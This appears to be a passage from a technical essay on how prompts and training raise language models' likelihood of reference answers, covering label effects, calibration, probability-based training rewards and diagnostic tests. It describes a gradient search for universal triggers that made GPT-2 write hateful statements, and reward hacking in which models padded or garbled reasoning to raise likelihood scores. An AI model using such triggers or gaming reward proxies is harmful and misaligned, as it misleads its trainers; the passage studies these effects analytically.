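Some results differ from these averages. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points. Several models were also hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

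Min and colleagues measured performance, but *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) also reports the probability of the right answer. The models had to name the animal in a short description, choosing from "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish". The table shows the results for descriptions of dogs when the models were given zero or eight worked examples.

| Labels in the examples | Pythia-1B: probability of "dog" | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: probability of "dog" | Accuracy |
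|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.000 | 80% | 0.002 | 95% |
| All four labels, balanced | 0.327 | 78% | 0.563 | 78% |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" only | 0.035 | 1% | 0.345 | 44% |
| "Cat" only | 0.047 | 0% | 0.006 | 0% |

Every set of examples in the table raised the probability of the right answer but lowered accuracy. With balanced labels, "dog" became more than 200 times as likely in the Llama model, while accuracy fell by 17 points. Even eight examples all labeled "cat" roughly tripled the probability of "dog" in that model, although it never ranked "dog" first. Without examples, the models gave almost no probability to any bare label, so almost any sign that the answer should be a label could raise the probability of all four.

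The third row is a real case like answer C. In Pythia-1B, the probability of "dog" was 9.4 times lower when it was missing from the examples than when the labels were balanced. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 1.6 times lower. The models treated the labels in the examples much like a complete list of answers. In a simpler version of the task, Liu labeled the examples with five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models gave those words together 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%.

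Later work also limits what one can conclude from random labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. Across eight tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labeled examples, and only 52.8% with swapped labels. Swapped labels consistently point to a wrong rule, whereas random labels are sometimes right and their errors follow no pattern. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that all the models it tested could learn the swapped rule from examples. Models can therefore learn from the pairing of questions and answers, even though much of the benefit of examples has other sources.

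The type of task also matters. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar experiment on two audio models. Shuffling the labels among the example recordings did not change how often the models used the right output format, but it made their speech transcripts worse. According to the paper, a transcript depends on the recording, so examples with the wrong transcripts can show only the format. For tasks with two or four possible labels, the shuffled examples could still show every possible answer.

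### Answers a model prefers before it reads the question

Models also favor some answers within a list. *Calibrate Before Use* traced GPT-3's preferences to three sources: how often a label appears in the prompt, how close it is to the end of the prompt, and how common the word is in GPT-3's training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. On a balanced dataset with 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

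A context that strengthens a model's preference for one kind of answer can have a positive average gain even when the model already gives all its probability to the listed answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each on every question, and a phrase changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. If 80% of the reference answers are "Yes", the average gain is 0.19 nats, even though the phrase carries no information about the questions. If only half are "Yes", the average gain is −0.22 nats.

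To correct for these preferences, *Calibrate Before Use* divides each label's probability by the probability it gets in the "N/A" test described earlier. With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on a news dataset with four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%.

Newer models have similar preferences. *RBCorr* (2026) finds that every model it tested on yes-or-no questions leans moderately toward "No". Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly.

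In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "must". They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "Yes" was right and one on questions where "No" was right. Guessing would score 0.5, and only nine models did better. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675. On questions without negation, the small model Qwen3-0.6B got 99.7% right when the answer was "Yes" and 3.0% when it was "No". Hasan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and reasoning might well improve these results.

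Many of a language model's preferences depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 prompts asking for an opinion, each with many plausible answers. Only about a quarter of the models' strong preferences remained when the researchers put the question in a different scenario. A context should be able to shift the rest fairly easily toward the dataset's reference answers.

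### How training stores typical answers

Training on reference answers can produce the same gain without any added context. The average log-probability of the reference answers splits into two terms:

Σ q(y) log p(y) = −H(q) − KL(q, p)

Here H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) is the entropy of the references. It does not depend on the model, so training can raise the average only by bringing p closer to q. A model that cannot match answers to questions gets the highest average by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the dataset. In the example with A, B and C, this raises the average log-probability from −2.37 to −0.95.

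Once the model has learned these frequencies, p₀ equals q and the ceiling on the average gain drops from 1.42 nats to zero, so a phrase that signals the usual kind of answer can no longer produce an average gain. But if researchers keep using the untrained model as the baseline, what the weights have learned about typical answers will still count as a gain.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a model's likelihood of the reference answers can rise while its accuracy falls. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer competition mathematics problems directly, without writing any reasoning. The average log-probability per answer token rose from −4.21 to −0.97, while the share of problems it solved fell from 17.1% to 14.4%. The comparison is not exact, because the untrained model wrote out its reasoning before the program scored the reference answer. For Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the log-probability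 also rose, from −2.19 to −0.69, and the success rate fell from 21.2% to 18.3%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the Llama model to reason, using either the probability or the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. When they always chose the most likely token, the two versions solved almost the same share of problems, 44.2% and 43.3% respectively. Their average log-probabilities per token differed much more, at −1.97 and −0.79. The researchers' explanation is that the log-probability reward teaches a model to leave some probability on every plausible answer, so it is rarely confidently wrong.

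On mathematical proofs, the log-probability reward shrank the model's reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. The reference proofs ended up with almost the same log-likelihood per token as after direct training on them (−1.1124 against −1.1127), so the improvement over the untrained model must have come from the weights, not the written reasoning. Some of the improvement may be knowledge of how to prove a particular statement, since the model still reads the problem, but the average alone doesn't show how much is that and how much is knowledge of what proofs usually look like.

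What a model learns from reference answers can also outweigh explicit instructions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify political texts using definitions deliberately attached to the wrong labels. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B chose the label that matched the given definition 10.8% of the time and the dataset's original label 55.8% of the time. The researchers then trained two models on the original labels of three datasets. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the trained model chose the original label more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Only one combination showed a reliable increase in following the given definitions, of 2 points.

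### One trigger for thirty sentences

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched directly for a single context that would make a whole set of long answers more likely. They wrote thirty hateful statements averaging ten tokens and looked for a sequence of six tokens that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. They call such a sequence a universal trigger.

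Trying every sequence of six tokens would take far too long, so the search used gradients to choose which tokens to swap, much like the later greedy coordinate gradient method. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search started from a trigger made of one common token repeated six times, then improved it as follows:

- The program computed a loss that falls as the tokens of the target statements become more likely, averaged over a batch of examples.
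- It computed the gradient of this loss for each trigger token, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in that token's embedding.
- For every token in the vocabulary, it estimated the effect of a swap as (e′ − e) · ∇L, where e is the current token's embedding, e′ is the candidate's, and ∇L is the gradient.
- It ran the model on the most promising candidates, because the estimate is only approximate, and kept the triggers with the lowest actual loss.

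The program worked through the positions from left to right and repeated the process. The same method works on other tasks with a different loss.

For GPT-2, the loss in the paper's formula is the sum of log(1 − p) over the target's tokens, where p is each token's probability. It falls whenever a token becomes more likely, but unlike the target's negative log-likelihood, it changes most for tokens that are already likely. A low average loss therefore does not guarantee that all thirty statements became more likely. Wallace and colleagues judged the trigger by what the model wrote, and 63 of 100 outputs contained an explicitly hateful statement. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, where 58% of outputs contained one.

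They had considered a stricter goal, a trigger that would make the model write one specific sentence after any user's text. They judged this impossible because a good language model continues the text grammatically, and no single sentence fits after every text. So they aimed instead for outputs with content similar to the targets. A shared topic also makes the search easier, because the program averages over the targets. A token that suits one hateful statement will often suit the others, but across thirty unrelated sentences its effects would tend to cancel.

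Normalization would allow all thirty statements, at this length, to become more likely at once. With a baseline probability of 0.01 per token, the 1/m limit would let each gain up to about 43 nats.

Wallace and colleagues also found triggers for models that answer a question by selecting words from a paragraph. For "where" questions, they put a trigger that included the target answer "new york" before every paragraph. When they changed only "new york" to "los angeles", the model answered "los angeles" to 49.2% of the questions, slightly more than with "new york". The other words in the trigger apparently made the model more likely to choose a place, whichever place it was. When the researchers cut every question to the single word "where", the trigger produced the target answer every time.

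In another test, a classifier had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made the classifier answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence had followed from the first. The classifier had learned this from its training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions. On a dataset of only contradictions, the same word would have looked like a very helpful context.

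## Scores computed from probabilities that escape part of the limit

The proof's last premise is that the score is a probability, or a number that always rises and falls with that probability. Some training methods use other scores computed from the same token probabilities, and these can rise for many answers at once in ways that probabilities cannot.

VeriFree, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the plain probability of the reference answer. RLPR, by Yu and colleagues, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity, adjusted for the length of the model's reasoning. The table applies these scores and two related ones to the complete answer "42", using the token probabilities from the first example. These are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at baseline, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 with a helpful context, which here is 100 tokens of reasoning. The answer has n tokens with probabilities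 p₁ to pₙ, and N depends on the length of the reasoning.

| Score | Formula | Baseline | With the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.36 | 0.684 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −1.02 | −0.38 |
| Log-probability per token | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.34 | −0.13 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning perplexity (NOVER), where lower is better | exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / (n × N)) | 1.41 | 1.02 |

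All five scores improve for this answer. They differ in whether one context could improve them for every answer, and by how much.

### Probability and log-probability

The limit applies in full to VeriFree, because its reward is the answer's probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that training updates computed from this probability are never noisier than updates computed by sampling an answer and checking it.

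The limit also covers the log-probability, but the same increase in likelihood can change the two rewards by very different amounts. The earlier context that made a 200-token answer about 50,000 times as likely adds 10.8 nats to the answer's log-probability, but only about 0.00004 to its probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore expect a model trained with VeriFree to learn almost nothing from long answers.

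JEPO averages the probability of the reference answer over several samples of reasoning and then takes the logarithm. The limit holds here too. For each sample, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so their averages also add up to one, and no set of samples can raise the average for every answer.

VeriFree also uses the reference answer's probability to set how strongly the model is trained to write that answer after its reasoning. Some earlier methods based on log-probability always trained at full strength. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Training at full strength teaches the model to write "6" anyway, which raises the likelihood of the reference answer without improving the reasoning. VeriFree gives this case little weight because "6" is unlikely after that reasoning.

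### Dividing by the length of the answer

Dividing a reference answer's log-probability by its number of tokens never turns a gain into a loss, because that number is fixed. So no context can raise the log-probability per token of every complete answer either. But the division changes how much each answer in a dataset counts, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out. The gain of 0.64 nats for "42" becomes 0.21 nats per token, while the gain of 10.8 nats for the 200-token answer becomes 0.05.

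Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can reverse the sign of the average change. If a context lowers the log-probability of a two-token answer by 1 nat and raises that of a 100-token answer by 10 nats, the average change is +4.5 nats. Per token, the changes are −0.5 and +0.1 nats, which average to −0.2.

Dividing by length is riskier when the model writes the text that the program scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus based on the average log-likelihood per token of the model's own response. During training, this average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a measure of response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became repetitive.

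Multiplying the average length by the average log-likelihood gives a rough total of −728 nats before training and −1,140 after. The full responses became less likely even though their score improved. This can happen because an extra token never raises the total, but raises the average if it is more predictable than the earlier tokens were on average.

### Mean token probability

Yu and colleagues chose the mean because a single unlikely token can dominate a product. Their example compares an answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, but the means are close, at 0.54 and 0.55. With the mean, a model that would have used a synonym for the first word therefore loses much less of its reward than it would with the product.

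The mean also agrees well with human judgment. People marked eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or incorrect, and Yu and colleagues measured how often a reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one for the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, reports that RLPR's score reached about 0.90 on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a trained one. According to the review, probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Because the test compares responses to the same question, a gain shared by all of them would not affect the result.

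The mean token probabilities of different answers do not add up to one, so the original proof does not cover this score. A different proof shows that no context can raise it for every complete answer.

Suppose a program ignores the model's preferences and picks each token of an answer at random, with equal chances for all V possible tokens, until it picks the end-of-sequence token. After each pick, it records how much the context changes the model's probability for that token. If p is the probability at baseline and p′ the probability with the context, the expected change is

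(1/V) × Σ (p′ − p) = (1/V) × (1 − 1) = 0

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The expected change is zero at every step, whatever tokens came before, so the running total of the changes behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

A gambler with unlimited credit and time can profit from a fair game by playing until they are ahead. The optional stopping theorem gives conditions that rule this out. *The Martingale Stopping Theorem* (LaLonde, 2013) proves three versions of it. The version needed here requires that the expected number of steps be finite and that the size of each step have a fixed limit. Both conditions hold because the random answer has V tokens on average and no probability can change by more than one. The expected total change at the end of the answer is therefore zero.

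If a context raised the mean token probability of every complete answer, the total change would be positive whichever answer the random process produced, so its expected value would also be positive. This contradicts the theorem, so the mean token probability of at least one complete answer must stay the same or fall.

The changes cancel on average in the earlier two-symbol model. The context lowered the probability of stopping from 0.5 to 0.1 and raised each symbol's probability from 0.25 to 0.45, so the total change for an answer of k symbols is 0.2k − 0.4. Picking at random among the two symbols and the end-of-sequence token gives two symbols on average, so the average change is 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 = 0. As with plain probability, the result depends on scoring the end-of-sequence token. Unlike the original proof, this one does not have to count endless outputs, because the random process ends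 with probability one.

In practice, this guarantee is very weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the random answers average 100,000 tokens of gibberish, and any particular ten-token answer has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Tiny losses spread over the gibberish can balance large gains for every answer anyone would want to score.

### Gains from template tokens

The 1/m limit does not hold for mean token probability. Suppose the reference answers in a dataset all have the form "The correct answer to the question is 7.", with a different digit for each question. Each answer has ten tokens, including the period and the end-of-sequence token, and nine of them are a fixed template. At baseline, each template token has probability 0.5 and each of the ten digits has probability 0.1. A context that only describes the sentence pattern raises the probability of each template token to 0.99. The last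 column shows a context that also makes the right digit nearly certain.

| | Baseline | Pattern only | Pattern and right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each template token | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The right digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Mean token probability | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability | 0.0002 | 0.091 | 0.904 |
| Log-probability | −8.54 | −2.39 | −0.10 |

The pattern alone raises the mean score from 0.46 to 0.90 whichever digit is correct. The scores of the ten possible answers add up to 4.6 at baseline and 9.0 with the pattern, whereas their probabilities could not add up to more than one.

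The plain probabilities of all ten answers also rise, by a factor of about 470, which is within the 1/m limit because their baseline mass is only 0.002. But they sum to at most one, so no context can raise all ten above 0.1, and the model can get most of VeriFree's reward only by favoring the right digit. With the mean, all ten answers can score 0.9 at once, and favoring the right digit adds only another 0.09. Log-probability falls between the two, with the pattern adding 6.1 nats and the digit 2.3.

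The limit can fail for mean token probability even when m is the true mass on the answer set. Suppose a model fills in a form that asks about allergies. With probability 0.6 it outputs the end-of-sequence token at once, which leaves the field blank. Otherwise it writes the token "none", then stops half the time. These two complete answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, so m is 0.8 and no context can make both more than 1.25 times as likely. Now suppose a context raises the probability of a blank to 0.8, lowers the probability of the token "none" from 0.4 to 0.2, and makes the model almost certain to stop after it. The mean token probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for the blank and from 0.45 to about 0.6 for "none", a factor of about 1.33 for both.

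Real reference answers also contain many tokens that have little to do with the reasoning. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, found that most tokens in a long reference answer have similar probabilities whatever reasoning comes before them. Only about 2% to 3% of tokens respond clearly to the reasoning, and in a dataset of legal contracts the share is often below 1%. If four tokens in a 200-token answer (2%) respond, raising their probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.016 to the mean token probability. Raising each of the other 196 by just 0.02 adds about 0.020.

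In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper after a reviewer's comments. In one sample of its reasoning, the model correctly worked out that a section had moved, and in another it gave up. The average over all tokens was higher for the sample in which it gave up, mainly because the better reasoning had made the token "2" less likely. In simulations, they found that averaging log-probabilities was even less reliable than averaging probabilities, because the log-probabilities of very unlikely tokens can change by many nats for reasons of style.

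Their remedy gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary across samples of reasoning. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of token j's probability across the samples, its weight is

exp(ω × σⱼ) / (exp(ω × σ₁) + … + exp(ω × σₙ))

where ω controls how strongly the weights differ. This works well if the variation comes from the quality of the reasoning. But if only half the samples described the sentence pattern in the example above, the template tokens would vary between 0.5 and 0.99 while the digit stayed at 0.1. The formula would then give the template tokens more weight than the digit.

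### Subtracting the score without reasoning

RLPR includes a correction for answers that are easy to predict without any reasoning. If r is the mean token probability after the reasoning and r′ is the mean without it, the reward is

r − r′, with negative values replaced by 0

The subtraction removes whatever the question and the reference answer contribute by themselves, but it does not remove a template gain, because the reasoning causes that gain. In the digit example, reasoning that only describes the pattern scores 0.90 − 0.46 = 0.44, and reasoning that also finds the digit scores 0.53. Reasoning that describes the pattern but lowers the right digit's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 still scores 0.43. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that the subtraction does not identify a causal effect of the reasoning. The difference between r and r′ includes every effect the added text has on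 the answer's tokens.

Replacing negative values with zero also lets a phrase raise the average score. In the previous section, a phrase moved "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "No" from 0.5 to 0.2. If the end-of-sequence token is certain to follow either answer, that phrase changes the mean token probability by +0.15 when the reference is "Yes" and by −0.15 when it is "No". If half the references are "Yes", these changes average zero. Replacing −0.15 with zero raises the average to 0.075.

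### Reasoning length in the score

NOVER's reasoning perplexity escapes the limit completely. Its exponent is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, divided by

N = max(1, 1 + log L)

where L is the number of tokens in the reasoning. The paper introduces this factor to reduce a length bias in perplexity. It also means that longer reasoning improves the score even if it changes no probability at all.

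The table shows this for an answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −2 nats.

| Tokens of reasoning | N | Reasoning perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 7.91 | 1.29 |

The same happens for every answer that the model gives a probability below one. A context could even make every token of an answer less likely and still improve the score. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer's average log-probability per token could fall to −4.8 nats before the score became as bad as it was after ten tokens. A 20-token answer would have lost 56 nats by then.

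*NOVER* compares two responses to a medical question about cholesterol. The better one has a reasoning perplexity of 1.406 and the worse one 1.516. If the worse response's reasoning were 300 tokens long, padding it to about 1,300 tokens without changing the probabilities would lower its reasoning perplexity to 1.406.

The training method has several safeguards. It ranks the samples for each question by perplexity and rewards them by rank, rather than using the perplexity directly as a reward. Each sample also earns an efficiency reward proportional to the number of other samples that have both higher perplexity and longer reasoning. A sample earns neither reward unless it puts its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and the reasoning has a maximum length.

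Ranking limits the size of the reward, but longer samples still have an advantage. Suppose eight samples give the reference answer the same token probabilities and differ only in the length of their reasoning. The longest has the lowest perplexity and ranks first. The efficiency reward does not correct this, because it favors a shorter sample only if that sample also has lower perplexity. None does here, so all eight get zero. At −2 nats per token, a sample with 100 tokens of reasoning would have to make the answer's tokens about 1.8 times as likely, on average, to match the perplexity of one with 1,000.

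*NOVER* reports two kinds of failure under the heading "curse of proxy". With only the format and ranking rewards, the reasoning sometimes grew into long, garbled text. In other cases it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the question's academic field. The paper attributes both failures to a mismatch between the model in training and the slightly older copy that computes the perplexity. Updating the copy regularly helped a lot, and the efficiency reward and the strict format condition let training recover from some of the remaining failures. With all the safeguards, training ran for more than 200,000 steps without either problem.

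Because the divisor favors longer text, it could have contributed to the long, garbled reasoning, but it cannot explain the collapse to a keyword. No variant in this comparison removed the divisor, so its own effect is unknown. A keyword might have scored well by making answers typical of its field more likely, as described in the previous section.

### Rescaling over a fixed list of answers

A program can restore the limit by dividing each answer's score by the total for a fixed list of candidates. If the scores are probabilities, the result is each answer's share of the list's total probability. In the digit example, each of the ten answers has a share of 0.1 both before and after the context describes the pattern, so the template gain disappears.

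Rescaling works for any positive score, including mean token probability, because the rescaled scores always add up to one. When a judge model grades each answer separately, the grades have no fixed total. Yang and colleagues note that judges can reward responses consisting only of punctuation or a generic opening phrase.

Rescaling needs a good list of candidate answers, which is hard to write for essays or proofs. The candidates also have to resemble one another. If the reference answer is always a fraction and the wrong candidates are always decimals, a context that asks for a fraction raises the reference answer's share on every question. The limit does not prevent this, because the reference answer is a different string each time. Making every candidate a fraction would remove that gain.

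### Comparing samples for the same question

Many training methods generate several responses to a question and reward each one relative to the rest. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *GeneralThinker* combines with log-probability, a response with reward r gets the advantage

(r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response in the group contains the same phrase and the phrase adds the same amount to every reward, the mean reward rises by that amount and the advantages don't change.

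For the same reason, subtracting a baseline that is the same for every response makes no difference under GRPO. NOVER omits this step as redundant. In RLPR, the subtraction would also cancel in a group comparison, so only replacing negative values with zero could have an effect. Dividing by the length of the reference answer cancels too, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a gain still matters. NOVER's divisor depends on the length of each response's reasoning, so it cancels under neither GRPO nor VeriFree's method.

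The cancellation does not stop a model from learning a useless phrase. Suppose one of eight responses contains a phrase that raises the score of every answer, and the responses are otherwise equal. Under GRPO, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. As the phrase becomes more common during training, the advantage of using it shrinks and the penalty for omitting it grows. When seven of the eight responses contain it, they get 0.38 each and the one without it gets −2.65. Once all eight contain it, it no longer affects their advantages, so the comparison neither encourages nor discourages it.

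These advantages are the same whether the phrase adds 0.4 to the score or 0.0004, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This can harm training. In Xu and colleagues' paragraph-revision task, some groups contained no meaningful revisions, yet their responses still received clearly different advantages, and training eventually broke down. Xu and colleagues now skip questions on which the samples barely differ, and reject whole groups that fail basic yes-or-no criteria for the task. Yu and colleagues also drop questions whose rewards vary too little. This filter can remove a question once every response contains the phrase, but it keeps questions on which only some do, and the model learns to use the phrase from those questions.

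## How to test whether a context helps the right answer or any answer

A reference answer can become more likely because the model reasoned well, because it expects a certain format, or because the context contains the answer. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing the increase with the change in likelihood for other answers, on other questions, or with other contexts. No single comparison is enough, because each rules out only some of the causes.

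### A wrong answer in the same format

The most direct test scores a wrong answer to the same question alongside the right one. If the two match in type, length and format, a context that only signals the format should raise both equally. The result is a difference between two gains:

difference = gain(right answer) − gain(matched wrong answer)

The table uses the earlier question "What is six times seven?", with "48" as the wrong answer. It compares two contexts from earlier examples: the phrase "After careful thought, the final answer is:" and a helpful hint. The probabilities of "48" are made up.

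| | Baseline | With the phrase | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "42" | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.684 |
| Probability of "48" | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gain of "42" in nats | | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gain of "48" in nats | | 0.51 | −0.69 |
| Difference | | 0 | 1.33 |

The phrase raises the probability of "42" nearly as much as the hint does, but it leaves "42" six times as likely as "48", the same as at baseline. The hint makes "42" about 23 times as likely as "48". The difference between the two answers' gains is the logarithm of the factor by which this ratio changes, so anything that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

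Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer is a weak test. A context stating that the answer is even would pass against "43" but fail against "48". Using several wrong answers, preferably the ones the model gives most often, and reporting the smallest difference is better. Even then, a positive difference does not mean the model will answer correctly. If the context takes a wrong answer from 100 times as likely as the right one to 10 times as likely, the difference is 2.3 nats, but the model still usually gets the question wrong.

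A context could also favor "42" whatever the question, including questions whose answer is 48. Testing one question cannot detect this.

### Answers and contexts from other questions

A program can test for such preferences by shuffling the reference answers among the questions and subtracting the average gain of the shuffled answers from that of the correct ones. Both averages use the same answers, so favoring common ones does not raise the difference. The earlier phrase that favored "Yes" on every question had an average gain of 0.19 nats because 80% of the reference answers were "Yes". After shuffling, 80% are still "Yes" and the average gain is still 0.19, so the difference is zero.

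Some shuffled answers will be right by accident. If half the reference answers are "Yes" and half are "No", about half the shuffled answers are correct, which halves the measured difference. Shuffling can also pair a question with the wrong type of answer, such as "Paris" for six times seven. A context that only identified the question as arithmetic would then pass the test. Shuffling only among questions with the same type of answer avoids this.

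Another option is to keep the answers in place and shuffle the contexts. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tried this on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. The model first wrote its reasoning. They then kept, shortened or replaced that reasoning and asked the model for a short answer, with all ten paragraphs still in the prompt. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference answer.

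| Text in place of the reasoning | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| Only its final line | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| All but its final line | 42.1% | 50.2% |
| A placeholder | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| Nothing | 37.9% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning about another question | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The smaller model scored 6.2 percentage points higher with its own reasoning than with the placeholder, 10.1 higher than with nothing, and 40.8 higher than with unrelated reasoning. The last figure greatly overstates the benefit, because unrelated reasoning itself lowered the score. These models tend to repeat whatever conclusion the reasoning contains. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 51.1% of the smaller model's previously correct answers became wrong. In 29.6% of cases it gave the inserted title.

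The experiment measured accuracy, not likelihood, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the animal-naming test described earlier, worked examples made "dog" far more likely while accuracy fell. But the same problem probably exists for likelihood, because unrelated reasoning could make the reference answer so unlikely that almost any other text would look helpful by comparison.

Removing the reasoning also doesn't show how the model used it. Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b either continue from its stored reasoning or receive the reasoning and the evidence in a new request. When the model was given only the relevant paragraphs, removing the reasoning lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. They then paired the evidence with reasoning based on an edited version of the evidence that implied a different answer. The model followed the evidence in 24.0% of these conflicts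 when it continued from stored reasoning, and in 78.0% when it received both in a new request.

Another test is to use a context only on questions it was not written for. In *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026) put a solved mathematics problem before each of 100 other problems and measured the average gain in the likelihood of those problems' reference solutions, which they call Evidence Gain. This gain cannot come from the example giving away the answers, because the example solves a different problem.

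For a seven-billion-parameter model, Evidence Gain was positive whether the solved example was good or bad, as one would expect if any worked solution signals the format. But better examples produced larger gains. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the quality of the reasoning in about 17,000 solutions with correct answers, and the rank correlation between these ratings and Evidence Gain was 0.44 for the seven-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for a smaller one. The solutions' own log-probabilities correlated much less with the ratings, at 0.18 and 0.13.

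So a gain shared by many reference answers can still contain useful information. Some of the correlation may come from style, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the reference solutions and the rater may have scored solutions higher for resembling them. But Mei and colleagues also trained models with such examples placed before the questions, then tested them without examples. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.5 points higher at both model sizes than with the same training method without examples.

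### Unusual answers, endings and single tokens

To check whether a context only favors typical answers, one can group the reference answers by type, length and format and compute each group's gain. In the earlier example with three answers, the average gain was 1.19 nats, but the rare answer C lost 1.61. Hard questions may have unusual answers more often, so a smaller gain for unusual answers may only mean that the context helps less with hard questions. Including matched wrong answers in each group helps distinguish this effect from a preference for typical answers.

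The same answer can also be written in several ways, such as "42", "42.0" and "forty-two". A context that helps the model find the number should raise the total probability of all these forms. If "42" gains only the probability that the other forms lose, the context has changed only how the model writes the answer.

A plot of gain against the number of tokens, for both right and wrong answers, shows length effects. If right and wrong answers fall on the same rising line, the context is changing when the model stops rather than what it answers. This happened in the earlier model with two symbols, where every complete answer of n symbols gained 0.59n − 1.61 nats, whichever symbols it contained.

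Scoring each answer with and without the end-of-sequence token measures part of this effect. In that model, a three-symbol answer gains 1.76 nats without the token and 0.15 with it. Longer answers still gain a lot with the token, so the wrong answers used for comparison still need to be about as long as the right one.

Each token's gain can show where an effect comes from. In the earlier sentence "The correct answer to the question is 7.", most of the gain came from the template, not the digit. A matched wrong answer uses the same template with a different digit, so only the digit affects the difference in gain between the two answers.

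A gain concentrated in one token can be legitimate, because the first token of a name often determines the rest. After "Los", a model will usually assign a high probability to "Angeles" with or without a helpful context. But a single token can distort the score when the model is only choosing between synonyms, as in the earlier example from Yu and colleagues.

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a clipped log-likelihood, so that a few very improbable tokens cannot outweigh an otherwise reasonable continuation. Clipping can also understate a real error, because one of those tokens may be the digit that makes an answer wrong.

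The lowest gain is useful to report along with the average. A context raises the likelihood of every answer on a list only if the lowest gain is positive. Even a positive lowest gain does not show that the context helped, because a newline can make both "Yes" and "No" more likely. In a large dataset, a single odd question can determine the lowest gain, so the share of answers that became less likely is a steadier measure.

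Pooling problems can also hide a pattern. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and compared their lengths with the log-probability of the reference answer. For mathematical proofs, the correlation across all samples was slightly positive but close to zero. Within individual problems it was clearly negative on average, so the reference proof tended to be less likely after longer reasoning. Training methods that compare samples for the same problem respond to this within-problem correlation.

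### Where the probability came from

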